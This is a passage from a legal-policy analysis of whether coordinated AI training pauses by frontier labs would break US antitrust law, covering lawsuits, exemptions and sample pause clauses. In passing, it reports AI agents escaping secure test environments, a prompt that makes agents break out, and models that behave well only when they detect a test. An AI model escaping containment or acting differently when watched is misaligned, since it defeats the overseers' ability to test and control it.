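### What the labs restrained

The plaintiffs object to an understanding that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". Competitors can break Section 1 by making such an agreement even if they never carry it out. But the plaintiffs must still identify its terms, and a judge cannot easily forbid something as vague as "slower". Holland & Knight describe more definite limits that labs might adopt, such as a cap on the computing power used in training, rules on how training runs are structured, or limits on using AI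 to improve AI. None of the September statements set such a limit.

The plaintiffs could fill part of the gap by amending their complaint to include later events. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, and in November Anthropic postponed training its next model. So two of the four defendants delayed training within about two months of the essay.

However, OpenAI acted after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. It had first paused some of its training in August, before Amodei wrote anything about pacing. Anthropic said it wanted better security and alignment before it continued. A company acting independently might have done the same in either position. The plaintiffs would have stronger evidence if a lab with no safety problem of its own had stopped when its rivals stopped and resumed when they did.

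### What the subscribers lost

The Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that consumers who overpay because of price-fixing have lost property and can claim damages under antitrust law. The chatbot subscribers complain instead that they pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly. A joint slowdown would hurt them more than a slowdown at one company, because a Claude subscriber could normally switch to Gemini but would gain little by switching if Google had slowed down too.

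The timing weakens the damages claim. Six days is a very short time for a research delay to affect customers, and according to Fortune, the plaintiffs argue that the slowdown *would* reduce the value of subscriptions. The request for an injunction is stronger because it requires only a threatened loss.

Suppose the case survives and a court finds that the slowdown deprived ten million subscribers of an improvement worth $2 a month for three months. They would have lost $60 million, which the court would triple to $180 million. But if the labs would have spent two of those months fixing their own safety problems anyway, the agreement caused only one month of the delay, so the loss falls to $20 million and the award to $60 million. The plaintiffs accept that each lab may slow down on its own, which makes it hard for them to object to excluding those two months.

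The $2 would be difficult to prove, and the loss would differ between subscribers. A programmer might lose a lot if a better coding model is delayed, while someone who asks for recipes might not notice. The companies could argue that these differences make a class action the wrong way to decide the claims.

In another California antitrust case, ChatGPT users claimed that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. The judge refused to send the dispute to private arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The case is a poor guide to how a court would treat an alleged agreement among four rivals, because the claim was about one supplier's hold over one lab.

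### Would a real joint pause be illegal per se?

The companies could win *Buist* because they never made an agreement, and the judge would then have no reason to decide whether a real pause is legal. Antitrust lawyers disagree about how a court would rule if the four labs signed a contract to start no new frontier training for six months.

Felstead thinks the risk grows as the labs bind themselves more tightly. It is small if each lab decides for itself under public pressure, but much greater if they sign a contract to stop, because a court could see this as a "naked" restriction of output and condemn it per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. He finds them easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market. Holland & Knight reach a similar conclusion, and doubt that any safety reason, "however compelling", would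 save an agreement that a court had classed as naked.

This argument is very strong against the six-month contract. The labs would be promising to produce less until a fixed date, with no joint project, and *Professional Engineers* is a precedent against a defence based on safety. The argument is weaker against a pause that begins when a model fails a dangerous-capability test and ends when the labs have fixed the problem. Felstead himself accepts that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause of this type. To benefit, the labs would need to show that the length of the pause depended on the safety work.

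Felstead thinks the threat of litigation can deter labs even from lawful cooperation. A lab's chief lawyer could reasonably advise against a pause even if the lab had a 70 per cent chance of defending it successfully. Better legal arguments would do little to change that advice, but an early court ruling or a statute might.

### The language of slowing down

John Bergmayer, legal director of the consumer group Public Knowledge, thinks the labs have made their position harder to defend by the way they talk about the slowdown, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Competition economists look at whether an agreement reduces output before they consider its motive, and the labs announced the reduction as their goal. Bergmayer thinks they should have emphasised joint work on safety protocols and presented slower releases as only a consequence.

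Holland & Knight also think a court would see an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from one to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable.

The point about evidence is hard to dispute. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all publicly endorsed slowing down, and a plaintiff can read their words to a jury. But Bergmayer's reasoning limits how much better wording could achieve. If the effect on output matters more than the motive, a "safety protocol" that four labs designed to take six months is no better than a six-month pause. Holland & Knight's second version is better mainly because each lab keeps control of its own timetable. A lab that finished its safety work in two months could release its model while the others were still testing, which would be good evidence that the labs had not agreed to hold back.

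### Whether preventing a catastrophe increases output

According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them.

An example shows how a pause could increase output. Suppose the AI industry would produce 100 units a year for ten years, unless a catastrophe at the end of the first year destroys the market. A pause during the first year would reduce output by 50 units, while the catastrophe would eliminate the remaining 900. If the pause makes the catastrophe 6 percentage points less likely, it saves 54 units on average and total output rises. If it lowers the chance by only 1 point, it saves 9 units and total output falls. Over fifty years, the catastrophe would eliminate 4,900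 units, so a reduction of just over 1 point would be enough to offset the output lost to the pause.

This argument avoids the mistake the engineers made in 1978, when they asked the Court to put safety ahead of competition. Lawrence's labs would instead claim that customers get more AI in the long run. A judge might still regard this as the same defence in different words, because the engineers could also have argued that bridge collapses harm the bridge-building business. The labs would also need evidence of how much the slowdown would reduce risk, and experts disagree widely about that. A judge who applied the per se rule would not consider the argument at all.

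That is why Lawrence also needs the restraint to be ancillary. His claim is most convincing if the labs are building something together. Suppose they develop a shared system for containing AI agents, and agree not to run their most dangerous agents until it works. The delay then serves the project and ends when the system is ready. A plaintiff could answer by showing that the labs could have built the system without the delay, or that the delay continued after the system was ready. A general halt to training serves no obvious joint project. "Preventing a catastrophe" would probably not qualify by itself, because it is the reason for the restraint and not a joint activity that the restraint makes possible.

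### Quality as something rivals compete on

Roger Alford, now a law professor at Notre Dame, gave the earlier warning about manipulating quality in connection with the European diesel cartel. Companies manipulate quality in this sense when they agree with competitors not to improve a product. For example, four labs might agree to use a filter that blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests and not to offer a better one. A lab that had already built a filter that blocked 99 per cent could not use it, and customers could not buy the safer product. The labs could meet this objection by treating 95 per cent as a minimum.

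A minimum does not solve the problem for a pause, because capability is also a kind of quality. The subscribers in *Buist* say they are paying for models that improve too slowly, and they would have much the same complaint about a pause that stopped better models from reaching them.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has drawn a distinction that could help the labs. He argued that giving up on building better cars has nothing to do with refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. One carmaker can make that choice, but if all the carmakers make it together, they have to explain why each could not have decided for itself when its cars were safe. The labs could answer that a single lab which waits will lose to one that doesn't, but that is again saying that competition is the danger. The plaintiffs have already replied that rivals may not settle "among themselves" that competing is too risky, in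 a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

### Officials who see no need for an exemption

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks the labs don't need the exemption they are asking for. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that the antitrust laws don't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". He also said that AI companies don't have to coordinate to deliver safe products. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC in the same period, argued that existing laws deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also believes that labs have more room for joint safety work than one would think from the argument over a waiver.

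These views are persuasive for most of what safety teams would want to do together. If OpenAI discovers that its agents can escape from a common type of test environment, it can warn Anthropic without discussing when either company will release its next model. Such a warning is very similar to sharing information about cyberattacks, which the federal agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed.

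Kanter's assurance covers "legitimate" collaboration, but Felstead and Lawrence disagree about whether a joint pause is legitimate. Neither Kanter nor Khan approved one in these remarks. Mondaq adds that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, the capabilities of their models or their release dates. Khan's argument also has a gap when the danger is a catastrophe, because many product-safety laws take effect after a product has hurt someone, and a lawsuit against the manufacturer is little use if the harm is irreversible.

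Ferguson, the current FTC chairman, opposes an exemption for a different reason. He suspects that companies asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time are protecting themselves from new competitors, which he called "moat-digging". He was speaking for himself, not the agency. The labs could partly answer him by asking for an exemption that covered only specific safety work and left smaller companies free to compete. That would not answer Kanter, who thinks the lawful part of the work needs no exemption.

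### The Chamber of Commerce's panel

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts it had chosen how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree that safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The experts could answer that existing principles were good enough, or that the firms needed an exemption or guidance.

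Most of them opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several thought current law was sufficient, though one of them preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep the public safe. Another suggested that a standard-setting body could deal with safety under the existing rules. At least one contributor was willing to accept an exemption and feared a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated without an exemption or guidance.

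The result is a collection of opinions, not a survey of antitrust lawyers. The Chamber selected the contributors, printed their answers without names and did not say how many held each view. It describes them as coming from across the political spectrum, which makes their shared dislike of an exemption more interesting, but readers cannot check who they were or whether any work for AI companies.

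Their reasons are more useful than their numbers. One contributor, who favoured guidance, recalled that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. That history is a good reason to examine details of a pause such as who sets the test and whether smaller rivals can pass it, though it doesn't show that every safety standard is a pretext. Another contributor worried that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete. Agencies can change guidance more quickly, but the next administration could therefore withdraw it just after a lab has stopped training.

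The contributor who most directly challenged a joint pause objected that existing principles were not enough. If safety requires companies to compete less, a court that approves their agreement has to weigh the harm to competition against a different kind of benefit. The contributor thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably rules this out, and that judges who accepted safety as a reason would soon hear similar pleas for other social causes. In the claim about output, Lawrence tries to avoid that problem by counting the prevention of a catastrophe as a benefit to the market itself. The contributor wanted the agencies to issue guidance instead, although guidance cannot overrule the Supreme Court.

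## Legal routes by which rivals could coordinate

Labs can learn from agency guidance whether the government is likely to sue them. Other routes also protect labs against lawsuits by customers and states. There is no public record of AI labs using any of these routes to carry out a joint pause.

| Route | Who grants it | Protection from private lawsuits | Could it cover a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
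| Business review letter | Justice Department | None | In theory, but approval is unlikely |
| Advisory opinion | FTC or its staff | None | In theory, but approval is unlikely |
| Joint guidelines | Both agencies | None, though a judge may find them persuasive | Only if the agencies chose to include one |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Congress, in a law already in force | Partial | No, unless Congress amends it |
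| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The President or a senior official, with the Attorney General's approval | A defence for labs that keep to the approved terms | Possibly |
| Joint petitioning | Nobody, since companies need no permission | Yes, for the petition itself | Labs may ask for a pause but not carry one out |
| New exemption | Congress | As much as Congress chooses | If Congress says so |
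| Law that orders a pause | Congress | Yes, for what the law requires | Yes |

### Letters and advisory opinions

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before it carries out a plan. The department may reply that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter covers only the plan the company described, and Felstead points out that the department can still change its position. But the department has said it has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure, which should reassure executives worried about prison.

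In July 2020, during the pandemic, the US Justice Department cleared a plan by Eli Lilly and five other drug companies to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments. The companies wanted to produce more treatments sooner, and they promised not to discuss prices. Labs that wanted to pause, by contrast, would be asking for permission to produce less. The department could more easily clear a joint testing programme in which each lab still decided when to release its own models.

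Felstead sees no legal barrier to such a request from labs. He suggests that they may be afraid to ask, because the department's refusal to answer would add to the uncertainty and might lead to an investigation. He thinks the department could encourage them to come forward. A review can take months, so labs would need to ask about a pausing scheme well before any model failed a test.

At the FTC, either the Commission or its staff can issue an advisory opinion. If the Commission withdraws its own opinion, it will not act against a company for relying on it in good faith, as long as the company disclosed all the facts and promptly stops the conduct. Staff opinions don't include this protection. Neither type binds the Justice Department, the states or private plaintiffs.

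No agency can fully waive the antitrust laws. An agency can decline to sue, or explain how it reads an exemption Congress has already passed, as the FTC did in January 2025 for workers who organise. It cannot create a new exemption, as Mondaq notes.

### The guidelines of 2000 and the search for a replacement

From 2000 to 2024, companies could consult the agencies' joint *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The guidelines followed the courts' approach to ancillary restraints and added "safety zones" for projects the agencies would normally leave alone. A project qualified if its members held no more than 20 per cent of the market. A research project also qualified if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. Agreements that were illegal per se did not qualify.

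A pause could hardly have met the research test. If six labs could train a frontier model, a research project by three of them would qualify because three independent efforts would remain, but a pause by the same three would leave the other three still racing.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, they thought the document relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. He was chairman by February 2026, when the two agencies opened a joint inquiry asking the public what new guidelines should contain. The newsletter aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, quotes him as saying the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

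The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) links the inquiry to wider changes in how competitors work together, such as algorithmic pricing and new ways of sharing information. AI safety was not the inquiry's main subject, but according to Felstead, several commenters asked the agencies to protect safety work among AI labs. He wants the agencies to specify in new guidelines when they would assess a pausing arrangement under the rule of reason. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, proposed a market-share threshold of 25 per cent for joint research, which the leading labs' combined share would probably exceed.

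Comments closed in May 2026. The agencies had published no replacement by July, and in November members of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel were still asking for guidance.

### Why threat data are easier to approve than release dates

In April 2014 the agencies published a policy statement on sharing information about cyberattacks, and labs could use similar guidance for some safety work. The statement covers technical material, such as the signature that identifies a piece of malicious software or a method for blocking it, which companies can usually share without revealing prices, output or business plans. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department alluded to this statement when he offered the labs a meeting, and that the department was considering updated guidance.

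Suppose Lab A finds a prompt that makes its agents break out of their test environment, and it sends the prompt to Lab B. Lab B can fix the same weakness in its own agents and still release them whenever it likes, perhaps sooner than if it had found the problem itself. Now suppose Lab A tells Lab B that it will release nothing before March. Lab B now knows it can wait until March without losing customers to Lab A, but it has learned nothing that makes its model safer.

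Some safety warnings also contain competitively sensitive information. For example, "Our new model can design a computer worm" warns of a danger but also reveals how far the model has progressed. A lab could reduce the problem by describing the danger without giving the model's size, training schedule or likely release date.

In 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Unlike an agency policy statement, the exemption binds courts. But it does not permit companies to share "future competitive planning", which would normally include release dates. The act is temporary and lapsed for several weeks in 2025, so a lab would need to check that it was in force before relying on it.

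Felstead thinks the 2015 act might already cover some research sharing between labs, but he would prefer an express exemption for AI. A worm written by a model is clearly a cyber threat, but a model that behaves well only when it detects a test may not be, even though other labs would want to know about it.

### The research and production act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research more directly. Congress first passed it in 1984, when American companies complained that fear of lawsuits was holding back their research, and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, instead of triple that amount, for conduct the notice covers. Both protections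 also apply under state laws similar to federal antitrust law.

The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so labs could probably use it to build a common test for dangerous capabilities. Its rule-of-reason protection applies to companies that make or perform a contract. Labs that rely on an informal understanding, perhaps to avoid creating evidence of an agreement, may therefore not qualify for it.

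A pause falls outside the act for two reasons. First, the definition of a joint venture excludes, with limited exceptions, agreements that restrict how members market or supply products, which rules out a joint delay to releases. Second, it excludes limits on members' other research, such as a halt to each lab's separate training runs, unless the venture needs them to protect confidential information or its own results. A pause therefore remains subject to ordinary competition law, though the exclusions do not themselves make it illegal. Holland & Knight therefore describe the act's protection as only partial.

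Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to let labs limit output if they can show that the limits are linked to reducing a risk. The labs would have to agree on the limits through a transparent process, with a time limit and a right of review, and only after a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous new capability.

This amendment would protect the pause from the per se rule, but courts might still find it unlawful. Under the act, courts consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", and under *Professional Engineers* a court cannot count safety for its own sake. Congress would also need to tell courts to weigh the reduction in risk.

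Congress added standard-setting bodies to the act in 2004, but the protection covers only the bodies themselves, not the companies that take part. If an auditor shared by several labs qualified as such a body, a possibility Felstead considers worth exploring, the labs could still face triple damages.

### Voluntary agreements for national defence

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closest of the existing routes to covering a pause. If the President finds a direct threat to national defence, the government can bring competitors together to write a "voluntary agreement". It has used this power to secure commercial ships for the military and, in 2020, to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

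Congress requires a federal official to chair the meetings at which companies develop the agreement. Interested outsiders can normally attend, and the government keeps a transcript. The official must then certify that the agreement is necessary. After consulting the FTC's chairman, the Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. An agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

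In return, companies gain a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal and state law. To use it, a lab would have to prove that its conduct fell within the approved agreement and that it had followed the rules. It would lose the defence if the plaintiff showed that it had acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. The agreement binds only the companies that join it.

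The act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so the government could argue that a pause was needed to stop AI agents from attacking power grids or the internet. But past agreements mostly helped the government obtain more of something, and no court has decided whether a halt to AI training qualifies. The Attorney General would also have to explain why shared tests or separate pauses would not be enough. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, so his administration is unlikely to approve one by this route.

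### Asking the government together

Labs may jointly ask the government to require a pause. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), which concerned a campaign by railways for laws that would hurt trucking companies, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from jointly seeking laws, even if they hope to damage their rivals. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court applied this principle, now called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, to efforts to influence officials.

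Four labs could therefore write a bill that orders every frontier developer to pause for six months, and hire lobbyists to promote it. If Congress passed the bill, the labs' customers could not claim antitrust damages for the resulting delay. The doctrine does not protect a sham, in which a company uses the process itself to harass a rival without caring about the result.

The labs could not start the pause while they waited for Congress to act. The Washington defence lawyers who stopped taking cases in 1983 to win higher fees from the city relied on the *Noerr* decision. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that they could ask for higher fees but could not pressure the city by jointly refusing to work. Labs that halted training together until Congress regulated them would be using much the same method.

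Writing a private standard in the hope that governments will adopt it is also risky. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited new members to a fire-safety association to vote to keep plastic conduit out of its model code, which many states routinely made law. The Court refused to grant the campaign antitrust immunity, because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the outcome. An industry forum that set a release standard for AI models would have a similar problem.

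### Bills that would let labs share information

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The article cites a Bloomberg report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. It remained uncertain whether the exemption would survive the final negotiations. In early December, Congress had still not released the final text, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves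 closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

As described, the Banks-Schiff exemption would cover the warning about the dangerous prompt but not a promise to delay a release. A slightly broader draft by the Law Reform Institute, which Felstead supports, would protect both information and "assistance" that labs exchange to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from frontier models. A lab might argue that stopping its own training assists the others, but that stretches the word's meaning. The draft would also let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect.

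AI companies have asked for more than this. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that they had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In September, Amodei had written of a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express). Congress could grant that narrow waiver without allowing a coordinated slowdown.

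### An exemption or an order

The case for a broad exemption is that the labs understand their models better than Congress does and can respond faster. Congress would only have to say which agreements labs may make, not decide in advance when a model becomes too dangerous. An exemption could also make a contract to pause more reliable, because courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that break antitrust law. A lab whose rival broke an illegal pause agreement could not expect to recover the agreed penalty, but with an exemption it might.

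But an exemption would not require any lab to pause. One lab could refuse to join and get ahead of the others, and those that joined could choose terms that benefited them more than the public. An American exemption also would not protect the labs under European law.

A law ordering a pause would deal with both the lab that refuses to pause and the antitrust risk. Felstead gives the example of a statute that makes developers stop when their models cross set capability thresholds. Congress could leave the details of the thresholds to an agency, as Amodei proposed in November.

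The government can remove a model from the market without an agreement among labs. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis, a legal technology company sued, and the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. A statute with published criteria would give labs more warning and be harder to reverse quickly.

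The FRONTIER Act, the main safety bill in the House of Representatives, does not appear to order a pause. It would require developers of frontier models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. It is one of several bills that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made from a draft they published in June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was still in committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require safeguards and give the government a role in testing.

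The House proposals could still affect a conditional pause. Trahan's office said they would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, so a pause clause in a lab's published framework might depend on federal rather than state enforcement. Lau and colleagues report that the June draft allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day. If a court treated a long breach as one violation under California law, which allows up to $1 million per violation, the federal penalty could be much larger.

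### Keeping an exemption from shutting out rivals

Aidan Gomez of Cohere, like Ferguson, is suspicious of the largest companies, and he objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". A lab that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model passes it. Suppose four leading labs require a test that takes 50 specialists and a year of access to expensive computers. A smaller company that could not afford the test could not sell its model, even if the model were equally safe and the four labs sincerely believed the test was necessary.

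aicentral sees a similar danger in Project Glasswing, a group that Anthropic formed to search important infrastructure for security flaws. Members received exclusive access to one of Anthropic's most capable models. A ProMarket article argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1. The project shows how a group with a real security purpose can also give its members an advantage over outsiders.

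Congress could reduce this risk by opening any exempt scheme to all developers, publishing its tests and setting an end date. It could also copy the main safeguards in Section 708 by requiring an official to chair the meetings and the Attorney General to approve the result. These conditions would slow the labs' response, which matters if a danger requires action within days. A law that ordered a pause could also favour large companies if smaller ones could not afford to comply, but the smaller companies could at least argue against it publicly before Congress voted.

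Hanley and Rao want to structure the safety talks, rather than grant an exemption, until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. Mondaq advises companies to define any joint project narrowly and consider whether it could exclude others. Labs could include smaller developers in such talks and design a common test for models that attack outside systems. Each lab could then decide for itself what to do if its model failed.

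## How the law shapes the wording of a conditional pause

No lab has announced that it has permission for a joint pause, so a lab that wants to promise a conditional pause must word the promise to fit existing law. The example clauses below are written for an invented company, Lab A, whose frontier rivals are Labs B, C and D. They are not legal advice, and no court has ruled on wording like this.

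| Clause | Illustrative wording in Lab A's scaling policy |
|---|---|
| Own threshold | "If one of our models reaches our danger threshold before our safeguards are ready, we will stop training it until they are." |
| Follower | "We will stop frontier training when we observe that B, C and D have all stopped, and for as long as they stay stopped." |
| Matching | "We will stop frontier training seven days after B, C and D have each published this same clause." |
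| Shared auditor | "Whenever Auditor X reports that a model from A, B, C or D has failed its test, we will stop training similar models until X lets us resume." |
| Clearance | "Our matching clause has no effect until the law protects it from antitrust claims." |
| Legal order | "We will stop frontier training when a law orders every frontier lab to stop." |

The next table gives a rough legal reading of each clause and the odds that anyone would stop.

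| Clause | Is there an agreement? | Likely test under Section 1 | What must rivals learn? | Would the pause happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own threshold | No | None | Nothing | Yes, but perhaps only at Lab A |
| Follower | Probably not, without more evidence | None, unless a court infers an agreement | Whether the others have stopped | It would probably never start |
| Matching | Probably, once all four publish it | Per se rule | Whether the others have stopped, and how they worded their clauses | Yes, if all four publish it |
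| Shared auditor | Probably | Uncertain, with some chance of the rule of reason | That a model has failed | Yes, if all four sign and a model fails |
| Clearance | Arguably, but it has no effect yet | Depends on the form of clearance | Nothing until clearance | Only if the government acts |
| Legal order | No | None, for what the law requires | Nothing, since labs report to the regulator | Only if the legislature acts |

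### Promises a lab can keep alone

Lab A can carry out the own-threshold clause without anyone else's help or information, and Felstead sees little antitrust risk in a voluntary pause of this kind. According to Clubic, Mark Zuckerberg responded to the call for a slowdown by arguing that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their own models, since customers will never buy a dangerous product. This is in effect an argument for relying on own-threshold clauses. It is plausible for a model that misbehaves in front of its users, but less so for one that mainly endangers people who don't use it.

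Felstead's reading of OpenAI's Charter suggests checking whether a lab could carry out each commitment in a draft on its own. OpenAI could "stop competing" with a rival on its own, but it could "start assisting" the rival only if the rival accepted the help, which would probably take an agreement. Lab A can likewise pause on its own when its rivals do, as long as it relies on what it can see for itself, such as product launches and public reports. If it adds the word "verifiably" to its promise, it may need B, C and D to let someone inspect their training.

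The argument for the follower clause is that watching a rival's pause should be no worse in law than watching a rival's prices. *In re Text Messaging* (2015) gives this argument some support. Customers had accused four mobile carriers of conspiring to raise the price of text messages, and a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for the carriers. In a passage quoted by the law firm Duane Morris, the court said a firm may raise its price "counting on its competitors to do likewise", as long as it does not communicate with them about the increase.

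Lab A does communicate with its rivals, because they can read its policy. It could avoid this by keeping the follower rule secret, but then B, C and D would have no reason to respond to it. The carriers also won only after several more years of litigation, because the same court had refused to dismiss the case in 2010.

### Why nobody stops first

If all four labs publish the follower clause while they are training, each will see that its rivals are still training and continue. All four could therefore keep their promises for years without pausing.

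It doesn't help much if Lab A stops anyway, because Lab B has no duty to stop while C and D are still training. If A, B and C all stop on the same day, D has to stop, but the other three may resume as soon as they see that D is still training. Their clauses don't require them to wait for D to respond. For all *n* labs with this clause to pause, *n* − 1 have to stop first and stay stopped until the last one joins them. They could hardly arrange that without talking to one another.

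The labs could avoid the deadlock by each setting a different condition. Suppose B stops once one rival has stopped, C once two have, and D once three have. If A stops because its own model fails a safety test, B follows, then C, then D. But if B waits for two rivals instead of one, only A stops. And when A resumes, D may resume too, followed by C and then B. Varied conditions look less like a common plan than four identical clauses do, as long as the labs did not work them out together.

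Lab A could also pause first for 30 days and extend the pause only if the others join in that time. If idle time costs it $10 million a day, it risks $300 million. A plaintiff would probably call the announcement an invitation to collude, but Lab A could defend the 30 days more easily if it had safety work to do during them.

The follower clause is better at preserving a pause than at starting one. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and would not be the first to resume. Neither superpower was testing in the atmosphere at the time, so neither had to stop first, and they signed a treaty within two months. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training in autumn 2026 for reasons of their own. A lab in that position could promise not to be the first to resume. But once its safeguards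 were ready, it could no longer give a safety reason of its own for holding back, and would be doing so only because its rivals were.

### Publishing the same clause

The matching clause removes the deadlock because it takes effect once all the labs have published it, not once the others have stopped training. Labs A, B and C can each publish it and keep training. When D publishes it too, all four promises take effect together, and seven days later all four labs stop. No lab has to risk pausing alone. However, the last lab has a lot of power, since D can demand exceptions or delay publication while it catches up.

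The phrase "this same clause" is also hard to draft. If Lab D promises to stop releases while Lab A promises to stop training, A may decide that D has not published the same clause. The labs would want to compare drafts to prevent this, but a plaintiff could use those conversations as evidence.

If one lab adopts the matching clause and others follow, that looks like offer and acceptance, even if the labs never speak. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us wanted toy makers to stop selling popular toys to warehouse clubs, which undercut its prices. Each maker did not want to lose those sales to its competitors, so it was willing to stop only if they did too. Toys "R" Us passed the makers' assurances back and forth. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the makers had agreed with one another, as well as with the retailer. Labs using the matching clause would not need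 a go-between, because they could read each other's published assurances.

An agreement can break Section 1 even if nobody could enforce it, so the labs would have a weak defence if they replied that each wrote its own policy and can delete it at any time. These labs would also have put their plan in writing, whereas in *Interstate Circuit* the Supreme Court had to infer one from the distributors' conduct. Until Lab D publishes its policy, there may be no agreement among all four, but the FTC could treat Lab A's clause as an invitation to collude. In Europe, a regulator could also call the matching clauses a concerted practice.

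If a court found that the labs had an agreement, it would probably apply the per se rule. Felstead fears that a court would apply that rule to a negotiated contract, and four published clauses, though less formal, commit the labs to much the same thing.

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* explores another way to reach the rule of reason. Some Supreme Court opinions have treated the ethical rules of learned professions more leniently than ordinary agreements among competitors. To qualify, a rule must come from a professional body, not directly affect prices or output, and correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge a professional's work. The matching clause fails the first two conditions. An ethical code that forbids AI engineers to build unsafe systems might meet all three, but the paper claims only that engineers would have a respectable argument for the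 rule of reason, not that their code would be upheld under it. Such a code would also be a permanent safety standard that applied regardless of what rivals did.

### One auditor for four labs

Felstead suggests that labs sharing an auditor would have at least a plausible case for being judged under the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and its tests were objective and left it no discretion. Such tests would also make the promise more reliable, because a lab could not persuade the auditor to overlook a failure. But they would miss any danger their designers did not foresee.

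Courts have begun to consider rivals who rely on the same outside service. The law firm Steptoe starts its assessment of agreements involving AI with two disputes about pricing software, *Gibson* and *RealPage*. In *Gibson*, the Ninth Circuit in 2025 rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same software. The hotels were free to ignore the prices it recommended, and the software did not pass one hotel's confidential data to another. In *RealPage*, a federal court in Tennessee in 2023 allowed tenants to pursue landlords who had each supplied private rental data, knowing that their rivals were doing the same. The court applied the rule of reason rather than the per se rule.

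An auditor could keep each lab's confidential information from the others, as the hotels' pricing software did in *Gibson*. But Lab A would have to follow the auditor's finding, while the hotels were free to ignore the software's recommendations. The labs could make the finding a recommendation too, which would bring the arrangement closer to *Gibson*, but then Lab A would no longer be promising to pause.

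The start date of each contract also matters. If Lab A's contract takes effect only when all four labs have signed, A is again promising because the others are. If it takes effect as soon as A signs, A can argue more convincingly that it decided alone. At first A would have little more than an own-threshold clause with an outside tester, and each rival's results would begin to bind A when that rival joined.

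The auditor could limit what the labs learn about one another by reporting only that a model with a certain dangerous capability has failed, without naming the developer. With three possible developers, Lab B might still guess which one it was.

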